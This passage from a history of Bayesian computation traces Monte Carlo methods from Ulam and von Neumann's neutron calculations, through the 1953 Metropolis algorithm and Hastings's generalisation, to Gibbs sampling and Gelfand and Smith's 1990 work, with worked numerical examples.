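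Naylor and Smith (1982), in *Applications of a Method for the Efficient Computation of Posterior Distributions*, reanalysed the heart-transplant data and other examples, and found that integrating could lead to substantially different conclusions from approximating the posterior with a normal curve at its peak. But the number of points at which the posterior had to be calculated still multiplied with each unknown. Five points per unknown come to 15,625 for six unknowns and nearly 10 million for ten. According to *From EM to Data Augmentation* (Tanner and Wong, 2010), a history by two statisticians who took part in later developments, Smith and his colleagues reported in 1985 that they had succeeded with up to six unknowns. The posterior also had to be close to normal, so users often had to transform the unknowns first, for example by working with the logarithm of a variance.

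At the 1987 Valencia meeting, the econometrician Herman van Dijk recommended Laplace's approximation for well-behaved posteriors and Naylor and Smith's method for those that a transformation could make regular. For other posteriors with a single peak, he suggested importance sampling, which uses random draws. Smith and his colleagues had written in 1985 that new numerical methods and graphics were making Bayesian analysis "practical for a wide range of problems". This was true of problems with a few unknowns, but a hierarchical model for recovery rates in 20 hospitals has 22: a rate for each hospital, and the mean and variance of their common distribution. A grid with five points for each unknown would require more than two quadrillion evaluations, and Laplace's approximation was also unreliable if some hospitals had treated only a few patients.

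## Monte Carlo and the Metropolis algorithm in physics, 1946–1970

Los Alamos, the American nuclear weapons laboratory, first took up random sampling on a computer to study how neutrons multiply in a bomb. In 1953, a group there used the method to average over 448 unknowns, far more than the 22 that still gave Bayesian statisticians trouble in 1987.

### From solitaire to neutrons

In 1946 the mathematician Stanislaw Ulam was playing Canfield solitaire while recovering from an illness. He tried to calculate the chance of winning, then wondered whether it would be more practical to lay out the cards a hundred times and count the wins. *Stan Ulam, John von Neumann, and the Monte Carlo Method* (Eckhardt, 1987) prints Ulam's recollection that he immediately thought of neutrons. He described the idea to John von Neumann later that year.

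According to Nicholas Metropolis, a physicist at Los Alamos, in *The Beginning of the Monte Carlo Method* (1987), the physicist Enrico Fermi had already used this kind of sampling in Rome in the early 1930s. Fermi worked through sleepless nights and astonished his colleagues with his predictions of experimental results. Sampling by hand was slow, but electronic computers were now becoming available. Metropolis named the method after the casino because Ulam had an uncle who borrowed money from relatives when he "just had to go to Monte Carlo".

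In March 1947 von Neumann sent the laboratory a plan for following single neutrons through a bomb. Physicists had no workable formula for the whole population of neutrons, but they knew the probabilities for each event in a neutron's life. If a neutron travels 5 cm on average before a collision, the chance that it gets further than d cm is e^(−d/5). The computer can take a random number u between 0 and 1 and set the distance to −5 ln u, which is 3.5 cm when u is 0.5. Another random number decides whether the collision scatters the neutron, absorbs it or splits a nucleus and releases more neutrons. Von Neumann generated the random numbers by squaring a number and keeping the middle digits, so that 1234, whose square is 01522756, would give 5227.

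*Neutronics Calculation Advances at Los Alamos* (Sood, Forster and colleagues, 2021) describes the plan as 81 steps long. Von Neumann thought it might be enough to follow 100 neutrons for 100 collisions each, which he estimated would take five hours on the ENIAC, the first general-purpose electronic computer. Some histories date the first calculations to 1947, but *Los Alamos Bets on ENIAC*, by Haigh, Priestley and Rope, uses the machine's log book to date them to April and May 1948. Von Neumann's wife, Klara, who had no mathematical education beyond school, did much of the coding.

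### The error of an average

Metropolis and Ulam presented the method to statisticians in 1949, in the *Journal of the American Statistical Association*. Suppose we want the average of some quantity g over a probability distribution, and can make M independent draws from it. If g has standard deviation σ, the sum of M values has variance Mσ², because the variances of independent quantities add. Dividing the sum by M divides its variance by M², so the average has variance σ²/M and a standard error of

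σ / √M

If one in ten games of solitaire is won, playing 100 games gives an estimate of that chance with a standard error of 0.03, and playing 10,000 games gives one with a standard error of 0.003. Each extra decimal place takes a hundred times as many games, which makes random sampling a poor way to integrate over one unknown. But the number of unknowns does not appear in the formula for the standard error, whereas the number of points in a grid multiplies with each added unknown.

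Metropolis and Ulam gave the example of finding the volume of a region inside a 20-dimensional cube (retold in Hitchcock, *A History of the Metropolis-Hastings Algorithm*). A lattice with ten points along each side has 10²⁰ points. They proposed choosing about 10,000 of these at random and counting how many lie in the region. The fraction that do estimates the region's share of the cube, with a standard error of at most 0.005.

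That is little help if the region is tiny, because 10,000 random points have a 99 per cent chance of missing a region that fills one millionth of the cube. A posterior distribution for many unknowns is usually concentrated in such a region, and so are the probable arrangements of molecules in a liquid. The draws therefore have to come from the distribution of interest, but a computer supplies only uniform random numbers.

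### Rejection and importance sampling

The −5 ln u trick works for a single unknown whose distribution function has an inverse we can write down. *Rejection sampling* is more general. Robert and Casella (2011), in *A Short History of Markov Chain Monte Carlo*, credit both techniques to Ulam and von Neumann in 1947. Rejection sampling draws from a density proportional to a curve h(x) that never rises above a height c. It draws x uniformly over its range and a height uniformly between 0 and c, then keeps x if the height falls below the curve. The kept points are spread evenly under the curve, so values of x turn up in proportion to h(x).

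The drug trial's posterior is proportional to θ⁷(1 − θ)³ and peaks at 0.7. Rejection sampling always keeps a draw of 0.7, keeps a draw of 0.5 with probability 0.44, and keeps about a third of draws overall. It doesn't require knowing the area under the curve. But if there were ten unknowns, each with an independent posterior of this shape, rejection sampling would keep only about one draw in 47,000.

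*Importance sampling* keeps every draw and corrects for the wrong distribution with weights. It rests on the identity

∫ f(x) p(x) dx = ∫ f(x) [p(x)/q(x)] q(x) dx

where p is the density we want and q is one we can draw from. The left-hand side is the average of f over p, and the right-hand side is the average of f times p/q over q. With draws x₁, …, x_M from q, the estimate is therefore

(1/M) Σ w(xᵢ) f(xᵢ), where w(x) = p(x)/q(x)

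If we know p only up to its normalizing constant, we can divide by the sum of the weights instead of M, and the constant cancels.

Drawing from a well-chosen q can work better than drawing from p itself. A standard normal variable exceeds 4 about once in 32,000 draws, so 10,000 ordinary draws will probably include no values above 4. If we draw instead from a normal distribution centred on 4, about half the draws exceed 4. Each of these gets a weight of e^(8 − 4x), where x is the value drawn, and 10,000 draws give an estimate of the probability that is accurate to within about 2 per cent.

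If q is chosen poorly, most draws get almost no weight, and a good q is hard to find when there are many unknowns. If we draw uniformly for the drug trial, we need about two weighted draws to match one draw from the posterior. With ten unknowns of the same kind, we need about 2,000. The statistician W. K. Hastings (1970) warned in *Monte Carlo sampling methods using Markov chains and their applications* that in many dimensions the weights may all be extremely small, or a few may be extremely large.

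### 224 disks

The physicists who faced this problem in 1953 wanted to calculate the pressure of a fluid from the forces between its molecules. At temperature T, the probability of an arrangement of molecules with energy E is proportional to exp(−E/kT), where k is a physical constant. These probabilities form the *Boltzmann distribution*, and the pressure is an average over it.

Metropolis, Rosenbluth and colleagues (1953), in *Equation of State Calculations by Fast Computing Machines*, studied the simplest case, hard disks on a flat surface. Overlapping disks have infinite energy, and all arrangements without overlaps are equally probable. Their simulation used 224 disks with two coordinates each, hence the 448 unknowns. Placing the disks at random and weighting the results was impractical. Their formula for dilute systems implies that even at their lowest density, with disks covering 22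 per cent of the surface, a random placement avoids all overlaps about once in 10⁵³ attempts.

They therefore started from an arrangement that was already possible and changed it a little at a time:

1. Take the next particle and propose moving it to a random point in a small square centred on its present position.
2. Calculate the change in energy, ΔE.
3. If the energy falls or stays the same, make the move. If it rises, make the move with probability exp(−ΔE/kT), and otherwise leave the particle where it was.
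4. Include the resulting arrangement in the average, even if the particle has not moved.

A move that raises the energy by kT has a 37 per cent chance of acceptance, and one that raises it by 3kT has a 5 per cent chance. For hard disks, the computer rejects any move that causes an overlap and accepts all others.

The disks began in a regular lattice of 16 rows, with 14 disks in each. The group first ran the program for just under 16 cycles, attempting to move each disk once per cycle, and discarded those results so that the starting lattice would not affect the averages. They then ran 48 to 64 more cycles, or about 11,000 to 14,000 attempted moves. The algorithm rejected about half the moves. Each cycle took three minutes on the MANIAC computer at Los Alamos, and calculating the pressure at one density took four to five hours.

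They judged the error by comparing averages from successive blocks of 16 cycles. In one case the blocks gave 6,367, 6,160 and 6,377 for the number used to calculate the pressure. The typical error was about 3 per cent. Their results agreed with one existing approximation for tightly packed disks and with another for widely spaced ones. They also covered the densities in between, where neither approximation was reliable. They saw no sign of the disks freezing into a solid, though freezing did appear in later simulations on faster machines.

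In the neutron calculations, physicists knew the probability of each step and wanted to find the resulting distribution. Gubernatis (2005), in *Marshall Rosenbluth and the Metropolis algorithm*, points out that the 1953 method reversed the problem. The group knew the distribution and could invent any steps that would lead to it. The disks' random jumps do not imitate how molecules move.

### Who did the work

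The method became known as the Metropolis algorithm, after the first of the paper's five authors. The others were two married couples, Arianna and Marshall Rosenbluth and Augusta and Edward Teller. For fifty years hardly anyone knew what each of the five had contributed. According to a popular story, the three men worked out the method on a cocktail napkin at a party and added the women's names to placate them.

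Marshall Rosenbluth gave a different account at an anniversary conference in 2003, a few months before he died. He said that Metropolis had contributed only computer time. In his account, Edward Teller had made the crucial suggestion to average over possible arrangements of the particles instead of following their motion through time, which the MANIAC could not have handled. Von Neumann had pointed out that Monte Carlo could evaluate integrals, and the Rosenbluths had done the rest of the work.

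Arianna Rosenbluth, who had a doctorate in physics from Harvard, told Gubernatis that Augusta Teller, an experienced programmer, had started the code, but that she herself had written the final version from scratch. Marshall's account is one participant's memory from half a century later, when Metropolis and Augusta Teller were dead. But in his 1987 history, Metropolis had called the work a collaboration and claimed no special role. Betancourt (2017), in *The Convergence of Markov chain Monte Carlo Methods*, thinks "the Rosenbluth method" might be a better name.

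None of the five used the algorithm again. Their paper has since received more than 50,000 citations, according to Lopes's *Top 10 most cited MCMC papers, chronologically* (2026).

### Why the constant does not matter

The acceptance rule works for any distribution p, not only Boltzmann's. If the current state is x and the proposed state is x′, the algorithm accepts the move with probability

min(1, p(x′)/p(x))

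Suppose p(x) = h(x)/Z, where we can calculate h but not the normalizing constant Z. Then p(x′)/p(x) = h(x′)/h(x), because Z cancels. For the Boltzmann distribution, Z is an integral over every possible arrangement of the particles, but the ratio is exp(−ΔE/kT). For a posterior distribution, h is the prior times the likelihood, which is usually easy to calculate at any point. In the drug trial, the algorithm would accept a move from θ = 0.7 to θ = 0.5 with probability 0.44, and would always accept the reverse move.

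### A proof on three states

A *Markov chain* is a series of random steps in which each step depends only on the present state. For example, a chain might have three states, A, B and C, with weights 1, 2 and 3. The weights add up to 6, so the chain should spend 1/6 of its time in A, 1/3 in B and 1/2 in C. From each state, the algorithm proposes a move to one of the other two with equal probability.

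From A it accepts either proposal, since B and C both have greater weight. From B it always accepts a move to C, but accepts a move to A with probability 1/2, so it goes from B to A with probability 1/2 × 1/2 = 1/4. From C it accepts A with probability 1/3 and B with probability 2/3. If it refuses a move, it stays where it is:

| | To A | To B | To C |
|---|---|---|---|
| From A | 0 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
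| From B | 1/4 | 1/4 | 1/2 |
| From C | 1/6 | 1/3 | 1/2 |

Now imagine a large crowd of walkers who all follow these rules, with 1/6 of them in A, 1/3 in B and 1/2 in C. At each step, the share of the crowd that moves between each pair of states is:

| Pair | One way | The other way |
|---|---|---|
| A and B | 1/6 × 1/2 = 1/12 | 1/3 × 1/4 = 1/12 |
| A and C | 1/6 × 1/2 = 1/12 | 1/2 × 1/6 = 1/12 |
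| B and C | 1/3 × 1/2 = 1/6 | 1/2 × 1/3 = 1/6 |

Every flow equals its reverse, a condition called *detailed balance*, so the number of walkers in each state stays the same. This holds for any number of states. If the algorithm is as likely to propose j from i as i from j, and q is that probability, the flow from i to j is

pᵢ × q × min(1, pⱼ/pᵢ) = q × min(pᵢ, pⱼ)

and exchanging i and j leaves the right-hand side unchanged.

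The probabilities for a single walker who starts in A also approach the correct ones. After one step they are 0, 0.5 and 0.5, after two steps 0.21, 0.29 and 0.50, and after four steps 0.169, 0.331 and 0.500. To see why, let a second walker start in a state drawn from the correct distribution. Detailed balance keeps the second walker's probabilities correct at every step. The two walk independently until they land on the same state, then move together. They are certain to meet eventually, so the first walker's probabilities approach the second's. With finitely many states, the argument needs only that the chain can get from any state to any other and that it is not periodic, meaning that its returns to a state are not limited to multiples of some number of steps greater than one.

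When a move is refused, the walker's current state must be counted again. Recording a state only when the walker moved would give A, B and C in the proportions 0.25, 0.375 and 0.375. Metropolis and colleagues stressed this in their own proof, which also used balanced flows. The proof did not at first convince the chemist John Kirkwood, a consultant to the laboratory. Marshall Rosenbluth wrote out a more detailed one for him, but Kirkwood had become convinced on his own before he needed it.

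The proof does not show how long the chain takes to settle. Metropolis and colleagues noted that the algorithm rejects most proposed moves if they are too large, and that the arrangement hardly changes if they are too small. They gave no formula for the best size.

### Hastings's version for statisticians

Statisticians at first took the algorithm for a physicist's tool. As Hitchcock notes, John Hammersley and David Handscomb listed it in their 1964 textbook on Monte Carlo only as a way to solve problems in statistical mechanics. In 1970 the leading statistics journal *Biometrika* published a paper by Hastings, of the University of Toronto, that presented the algorithm as a way to sample from almost any distribution.

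He also removed a restriction. The 1953 rule requires the algorithm to be as likely to propose j from i as i from j. If qᵢⱼ is the probability of proposing j from i, Hastings's version accepts the move with probability

min(1, pⱼ qⱼᵢ / (pᵢ qᵢⱼ))

This corrects for proposals that favour some states. Suppose A, B and C stand in a row and have target probabilities 1/6, 1/3 and 1/2. From A or C the algorithm always proposes B, and from B it proposes A or C with probability 1/2 each. Under the 1953 rule, it would spend half of its time in B instead of a third, because so many proposals lead there. Hastings's rule accepts every move except those from C to B, which it accepts with probability 1/3. The flow from A to B is then 1/6 × 1 = 1/6, and the flow from B to A is 1/3 × 1/2 = 1/6. The flow from B to C is 1/3 × 1/2 = 1/6, and the flow from C to B is 1/2 × 1/3 = 1/6. Statisticians call this general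 form the *Metropolis–Hastings algorithm*.

Hastings showed that a program can change one unknown at a time, in a fixed order, provided each change preserves the target distribution. He also explained how to estimate the error, which is harder than for independent draws because each state resembles the one before. He divided a run into blocks and measured how much their averages varied. In one test he estimated the mean of a standard normal distribution, which is zero, using 1,000 steps of at most 1 unit each. He got −0.12 with a standard error of 0.11. A thousand independent draws would have had a standard error of about 0.03, so the run was only about as precise as 80 independent draws.

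His estimate of the error could also be badly wrong. When he started at 1 and allowed steps of at most 0.001, he got a mean of 1.001 and a standard error of 0.002. The chain had barely left its starting point, so its blocks all covered the same small part of the distribution and had similar averages. He recommended trying the method on problems with known answers, comparing different parts of a run, and starting in a region of high probability. In a test on random 50 × 50 matrices, where the right answer was 1, a poor starting point gave 3.5 with a standard error of 1.5, and a better one gave 0.96 with a standard error of 0.03.

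### The best acceptance rule

Other acceptance rules also satisfy detailed balance. A. A. Barker, a physicist in Adelaide, used one in 1965. For symmetrical proposals, it accepts a move from i to j with probability pⱼ/(pᵢ + pⱼ). Between two equally probable states, Barker's rule accepts half the proposed moves, while the 1953 rule accepts them all. Hastings suspected that the 1953 rule was better because it moved between states more often, but wrote that little was known about the two rules' relative merits.

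His student Peter Peskun settled the question in 1973. Let r be the ratio in Hastings's formula, pⱼqⱼᵢ/(pᵢqᵢⱼ). Detailed balance requires the probability of accepting a move from i to j to be r times the probability of accepting the reverse move. Since no probability exceeds 1, the probability of accepting the move from i to j can be at most the smaller of r and 1. The Metropolis–Hastings rule uses this maximum for every move. Peskun proved that, for chains with finitely many states, accepting more often can never increase the error of an average over a long run. With the weights 1, 2 and 3, estimating how often C occurs takes about 2.1 times as many steps under Barker's rule as under the Metropolis–Hastings rule.

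Peskun's theorem compares acceptance rules for the same proposals, so it does not help in choosing the proposals. In Hastings's tests, that choice mattered far more than the acceptance rule, because steps of 0.001 ruin the estimate under either rule.

### No Bayesian purpose

The Los Alamos group studied bombs and fluids, and Hastings took his examples from standard probability distributions, random matrices and the expected values of ordered observations. None of the researchers discussed in this section was trying to compute a posterior distribution. Martin and colleagues observe that, of the main early methods for computing the integrals needed in Bayesian inference, only Laplace's was devised for inverse probability.

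The Metropolis algorithm suits Bayesian inference well because it does not require the normalizing constant in Bayes' theorem, which is often hard to compute. A journal that Bayesian statisticians read had published the algorithm by 1970, but they made little use of it for another two decades.

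## Sampling reaches Bayesian statistics, 1978–1990

Bayesians first used random sampling in the form of importance sampling, which draws from a convenient distribution and corrects the draws with weights. In *Bayesian Estimates of Equation System Parameters* (1978), Kloek and van Dijk applied it to a small model of a national economy. Martin and colleagues call this the first use of importance sampling to compute a posterior average. But the British statistician Anthony O'Hagan noted in 1987 that a researcher named Stewart had used Monte Carlo integration for Bayesian problems several years earlier.

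In an economic model, several equations hold at once. For example, consumption depends on income, and income includes what other people spend on consumption. Economists may also know roughly how such quantities behave in the long run, but a conjugate prior usually can't express that knowledge. Kloek and van Dijk could choose their priors quite freely because the computer only had to calculate the prior times the likelihood at each draw. The amount of computation also did not have to grow exponentially with the number of unknowns, as it does with a grid.

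### A few draws with nearly all the weight

The method depends on a good choice of distribution to draw from. Suppose an economist wants to know what share of any extra income people spend. The posterior for this share is normal with mean 0.60 and standard deviation 0.10, but the economist does not know that and draws from a normal distribution centred on 0.90, with the same standard deviation. Five typical draws might be:

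| Draw | Weight relative to the first draw | Share of total weight |
|---|---|---|
| 0.75 | 1 | 90% |
| 0.83 | 0.091 | 8% |
| 0.89 | 0.015 | 1.4% |
| 0.94 | 0.0033 | 0.3% |
| 1.02 | 0.0003 | 0.03% |

The weighted average is 0.76, which is little more than the value of the first draw and a long way from 0.60.

Small mismatches compound as the number of unknowns grows. Suppose the unknowns are independent and normal, and the distribution the economist draws from is 1.5 times as wide as the posterior for each. With one unknown, about 1.2 weighted draws are worth one draw from the posterior itself. It takes about 5 weighted draws with 9 unknowns, about 40 with 20, and about 100 million with 100.

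A distribution that is too narrow is more dangerous, because the problem may not show in the weights. If its standard deviation is half the posterior's, a draw two posterior standard deviations from the centre has 400 times the weight of a draw at the centre. Only one draw in 16,000 falls that far out, so a run of 1,000 will probably contain none. The weights will then look fairly even, although the run has missed a region that holds about 5 per cent of the posterior.

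In 1980 van Dijk and Kloek, in *Further Experience in Bayesian Analysis Using Monte Carlo Integration*, moved on to a model with nine unknowns and used optimization methods to find suitable distributions to draw from. For models with dozens of unknowns, it was very hard to find a distribution that was close enough.

### Restoring a picture one pixel at a time

*Gibbs sampling* redraws each unknown in turn from its *full conditional* distribution, which is its distribution given the data and the current values of all the other unknowns. It does not need an approximation to the whole posterior. The mathematicians Stuart and Donald Geman named the method in a 1984 paper on restoring blurred and noisy pictures.

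A black-and-white picture of 64 by 64 pixels has 4,096 unknowns and about 10¹²³³ possible versions, so nobody could add up prior times likelihood over all of them. The Gemans used a prior in which each pixel depends directly only on its neighbours. In a simplified version, each matching pair of neighbouring pixels doubles the picture's prior probability, and noise reverses each pixel with probability 0.2.

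Suppose the computer has reached a pixel that looks black in the noisy picture, and its four neighbours are currently white. A white pixel would match all four, so the prior odds are 2⁴, or 16 to 1, in favour of white. The noisy picture favours black by 0.8 to 0.2, or 4 to 1. Combining the two gives odds of 4 to 1 on white, so the computer makes the pixel white with probability 0.8. If only three neighbours were white, the prior odds would be 2³ to 2, or 4 to 1, and the probability would be one half. The rest of the picture does not affect this calculation. The computer then moves to the next pixel, and after many passes the pictures it produces are draws from the posterior.

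The Gemans' own model had shades of grey, blurring, and unobserved edges between objects. They mainly wanted the single most probable picture, so they gradually sharpened the distribution until the draws settled near its peak. According to Tanner and Wong, the Gemans were the first to propose simulating a posterior with a Markov chain, though physicists already used similar algorithms. The Gibbs sampler is named after the physicist Josiah Willard Gibbs because the Gemans' distribution for pictures resembled one he had studied.

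The British statistician Julian Besag had come close a decade earlier. In 1974 he published a theorem by John Hammersley and Peter Clifford about how full conditional distributions determine a joint distribution. For two unknowns x and y, and any fixed values x₀ and y₀,

p(x, y) / p(x₀, y₀) = [p(x | y₀) / p(x₀ | y₀)] × [p(y | x) / p(y₀ | x)]

The right-hand side contains only conditional distributions, so they determine the joint distribution up to a constant, provided none of the probabilities is zero. Robert and Casella report that in 1975 Besag doubted the resulting sampling method would be of much use for unknowns with more than two possible values.

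### Adding variables to make a posterior easier

In 1987, Martin Tanner and Wing Hung Wong applied repeated conditional draws to standard statistical models. Their method, *data augmentation*, adds unobserved variables z to a problem with unknowns θ and data y. It helps when p(θ | y) is hard to draw from but p(θ | y, z) and p(z | θ, y) are both easy.

One of their examples comes from genetics. Researchers sorted 197 animals into four classes whose probabilities depend on θ, a measure of how closely two genes are linked:

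| Class | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability | 1/2 + θ/4 | (1 − θ)/4 | (1 − θ)/4 | θ/4 |
| Animals | 125 | 18 | 20 | 34 |

The likelihood is proportional to (2 + θ)¹²⁵(1 − θ)³⁸θ³⁴. Without the first factor, a beta prior would give a beta posterior. That factor arises because the first class combines two groups of animals, one with probability 1/2 and the other with probability θ/4. Let z be the number of the 125 animals in the second group. If we knew z, a uniform prior would give θ a Beta(z + 35, 39) posterior. If we knew θ, each of the 125 animals would belong to the second group with probability θ/(2 + θ).

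The computer therefore alternates between the two. If it starts from θ = 0.5, each of the 125 animals has a probability of 0.2 of belonging to the second group, and the computer might draw z = 27. It then draws θ from Beta(62, 39), which has a mean of 0.61, and gets perhaps 0.64. This raises each animal's probability to 0.24, and the computer draws a new z. After enough rounds, the values of θ are draws from its posterior, and the user can ignore z.

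The same method handles the thick-tailed prior that conjugate updating could not. Suppose someone expects a potato to weigh 150 grams and the balance reads 200. The prior can be a normal distribution whose standard deviation is unknown. A prior standard deviation of 10 grams gives a posterior mean of 175 grams, as before, and one of 50 grams gives 198. The computer averages over both possibilities by drawing the standard deviation and the weight in turn, and each step is conjugate.

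Tanner and Wong took the extra variables from the EM algorithm, which Arthur Dempster, Nan Laird and Donald Rubin had published in 1977 to find the peak of a likelihood when some data are missing. In their 1987 paper they carried a collection of draws from one round to the next, and mentioned a single draw, which gives a Markov chain, only as an "extreme case". Carl Morris, a discussant of the paper, suggested that unknown parameters could count as missing data too, and wrote out what is now called the Gibbs sampler for a hierarchical model. Robert and Casella think the paper had a limited effect because its name made the method seem to apply only to missing data and its proofs used difficult mathematics.

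### One scheme for ordinary models

Alan Gelfand and Adrian Smith combined the two lines of work in *Sampling-Based Approaches to Calculating Marginal Densities* (1990). They showed that with two unknowns the Gemans' method and a simplified version of Tanner and Wong's are identical. They then wrote out the full conditional distributions for six common kinds of model, including regression with errors in the explanatory variable and samples with missing measurements. The advantage of sampling was that users didn't need to be experts in numerical integration. Gelfand and Smith did not claim that it was faster than integration done by an expert.

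One of their models was for repeated measurements on several groups. *Illustration of Bayesian Inference in Normal Data Models Using Gibbs Sampling*, a companion report by Gelfand, Hills and colleagues (1989), applied it to artificial data with six batches of five measurements. Each measurement is the true mean of its batch, θᵢ, plus a normal error with variance σ². The six true means come from a normal distribution with mean μ and variance A. The nine unknowns are the six true means, μ, A and σ².

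The data are deliberately awkward. The batch averages have a variance of 1.67, although measurement error alone would be expected to produce 2.99. The standard estimate of A is the first figure minus the second, which gives −1.32, but a variance cannot be negative. The statisticians who generated the data had set A to 4.

To get the full conditionals, multiply the priors by the likelihood and keep only the factors that contain the unknown in question. For the two variances, the conjugate prior is the *inverse gamma* distribution, whose density is proportional to x^(−a−1)e^(−b/x) and whose mean is b/(a − 1). One of the priors that Gelfand and colleagues used for A has a = 1/2 and b = 1. Their prior for σ² is proportional to 1/σ², and a flat prior will do for μ. Given everything else:

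- Each θᵢ is normal with mean (1 − B)ȳᵢ + Bμ and variance (1 − B)V. Here ȳᵢ is the batch average, V = σ²/5 and B = V/(V + A).
- μ is normal. Its mean is the average of the six θᵢ and its variance is A/6.
- A is inverse gamma with a = 3.5 and b = 1 + ½ Σ(θᵢ − μ)².
- σ² is inverse gamma with a = 15 and b = ½ ΣΣ(yᵢⱼ − θᵢ)², where the sum runs over all 30 measurements yᵢⱼ.

The formula for θᵢ is the same one that pulled the five hospitals' results towards their average, but the computer now draws a value of A instead of integrating over A.

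For example, six normal densities contribute A⁻³ exp(−Σ(θᵢ − μ)²/2A) to the distribution of A, and the prior contributes A^(−3/2)e^(−1/A). The product has the form of an inverse gamma density with the values of a and b above.

### One cycle with numbers

Start with each θᵢ at its batch average and μ at the overall average, 5.67. The squared distances of the θᵢ from μ add up to 8.34, and those of the 30 measurements from their own θᵢ add up to 358.70. The first three draws might be:

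| Unknown | Distribution given the rest | Draw |
|---|---|---|
| A | Inverse gamma, a = 3.5, b = 1 + 8.34/2 = 5.17 | 1.6 |
| σ² | Inverse gamma, a = 15, b = 358.70/2 = 179.35 | 12 |
| μ | Normal, mean 5.67, variance 1.6/6 = 0.27 | 6.00 |

To draw from an inverse gamma distribution, the computer divides b by a draw from a gamma distribution with shape a and scale 1. With these values V is 12/5 = 2.4 and B is 2.4/(2.4 + 1.6) = 0.6. Each θᵢ therefore has a mean of 0.4 times its batch average plus 0.6 times 6.00, and a variance of 0.4 × 2.4 = 0.96:

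| Batch | Average | Mean of θᵢ given the rest | Draw |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6.23 | 6.09 | 5.58 |
| 2 | 4.66 | 5.46 | 6.28 |
| 3 | 7.52 | 6.61 | 6.87 |
| 4 | 5.68 | 5.87 | 4.76 |
| 5 | 6.08 | 6.03 | 6.63 |
| 6 | 3.83 | 5.13 | 4.79 |

That completes one cycle. The next cycle begins by drawing A again, now with b = 3.21 because the new θᵢ lie closer to the new μ.

This works because if all nine values already come from the posterior, and we redraw one from its distribution given the other eight, the nine values still come from the posterior. Gibbs sampling is a special case of the Metropolis–Hastings algorithm. It proposes each new value with that value's probability given the rest, so Hastings's ratio is always 1 and the algorithm accepts every move.

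The chain must also be able to reach every part of the posterior. If two unknowns are always equal, neither can change while the other stays fixed, so the sampler never moves. If they are normal with a correlation of 0.99, the sampler moves so slowly that 100 cycles give about as much information as one independent draw.

### Answering questions from the stored draws

After discarding the early cycles, the user stores the nine values from each later one as a row in a table. Each row is a draw from the joint posterior of all nine unknowns, so the user can answer a question about any combination of them by simple arithmetic:

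- The average of the column for A estimates its posterior mean.
- The share of rows in which θ₃ is the largest of the six estimates the probability that batch 3 has the highest true mean. The row above counts as a yes.
- The ratio A/σ² is 1.6/12 = 0.13 in this row. The ratios from all the rows form a sample from its posterior.
- To predict a measurement from a new batch, the user draws a batch mean from a normal distribution with that row's μ and A, then adds an error with that row's σ².
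- To choose between actions, the user calculates the loss from each action in every row and picks the action with the lowest average.

With quadrature, a new question could mean a new set of integrals. Here the user can return to the same table.

Gelfand and Smith also improved on the plain averages. For the mean of θ₃, they would use 6.61 from this row instead of 6.87, because 6.61 is the average of all the values the computer might have drawn at that step. To get independent rows, they ran many separate chains and kept only the last row of each. For a model of failure rates in ten pumps, with 11 unknowns, they ran each chain for ten cycles, and even ten chains gave posterior curves that were hard to tell apart from the exact ones.

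In another example they compared Gibbs sampling with a form of importance sampling. The correct probability was 0.05. Gibbs sampling gave 0.050 on average after four cycles of ten chains, while importance sampling gave 0.105 with 40 draws and 0.150 with 200. Importance sampling can do better than this, because they had used a crude default distribution for it, but finding a better distribution is the hard part of that method.

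Gelfand and colleagues then analysed the growth of 30 young rats, a problem with 66 unknowns, far too many for a grid. They also analysed five groups whose true means were known to be in increasing order, although the sample averages of the last two, 6.40 and 4.81, were out of order. To respect the known order, they only had to change the sampler so that it drew each mean from the part of its normal distribution between the current values of the neighbouring means.

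Gibbs sampling cannot supply information that the data lack. For the six batches, the posterior for A was almost the same as the prior. Gelfand and colleagues also tried a prior proportional to 1/A and reported that the sampler converged within 20 cycles, but that prior gives no proper posterior. The data are compatible with six equal batch means, so the likelihood does not fall to zero as A approaches zero, where the area under 1/A is infinite. Each full conditional is still a proper distribution, so the program runs without an error. Robert and Casella note that statisticians did not work out the conditions for avoiding this problem until 1996.

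### Is Monte Carlo unsound?

Some Bayesians objected to random sampling on principle. In his 1987 paper "Monte Carlo is fundamentally unsound", O'Hagan argued that the method uses irrelevant information while ignoring relevant information.

Suppose two statisticians want the area under a curve between 0 and 1, and can calculate its height at any point. The first draws points uniformly and averages the heights. The second draws points from the density 2x, which favours larger values, and corrects for this by dividing each height by 2x before averaging. By chance, both get the points 0.3, 0.6 and 0.9, where the heights are 2, 3 and 4. The first estimates the area as 3.00 and the second as 2.69. They have the same information about the curve, and their estimates differ only because of how they chose the points. This should disturb a Bayesian who accepts the likelihood principle, and so thinks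 an experimenter's stopping rule is irrelevant.

The plain average also ignores where the points fell. If the first statistician had drawn 0.3 once and 0.9 twice, the estimate would be (2 + 4 + 4)/3 = 3.33, although calculating the height at 0.9 a second time adds no information. Most of the curve would still be unexplored.

O'Hagan's alternative, now called *Bayesian quadrature*, treats the curve itself as the unknown. The statistician gives it a prior, calculates some heights as data, and derives a posterior for the area. Suppose that under the prior the curve wanders like a random walk whose variance grows by 1 over the interval from 0 to 1, and that the heights at 0, 0.5 and 1 are 1, 3 and 4. The posterior mean of the curve then joins these points with straight lines, which gives an area of 2.75, with a standard deviation of 0.14. With n equal intervals the standard deviation is 0.29/n,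 while the error of an average of n random draws falls only in proportion to 1/√n. For a given set of points and heights, the answer doesn't depend on how the statistician chose the points.

The practical reply is that more draws can make the error of a Monte Carlo estimate as small as one likes. With a million draws each, the two statisticians would disagree only in about the third decimal place. By contrast, Owen (2019), in *Unreasonable effectiveness of Monte Carlo*, points out that the usual versions of Bayesian quadrature take a number of operations proportional to n³ for n points, so 1,000 points need about a billion and 100,000 need about 10¹⁵. Monte Carlo also gives a simple estimate of its error, though Owen thinks that Bayesian methods could still help where the classical ones are weak.

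Measuring that error by how much the estimate would vary in repeated runs is a frequentist idea, and O'Hagan was right that a Bayesian needs some justification for using it. Good's principle that a decision should take into account the effort of thinking provides one. Modelling the curve carefully is worthwhile if each height takes a day to calculate and there is time for only 50, but using each height more efficiently gains very little if a computer can calculate a million in a minute.

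### Why it took until 1990

Gelfand and Smith's paper appeared thirty-seven years after the Metropolis algorithm. The statistician Robert Kass, whom Hitchcock quotes, attributed the method's rise to computing power, because by the early 1990s many researchers could run it on their desktops for problems that interested them. Robert and Casella attribute the delay partly to limited computing power, and partly to statisticians' unfamiliarity with Markov chains and their doubts that the method would work in practice. But they think all the pieces were in place by the mid-1980s.

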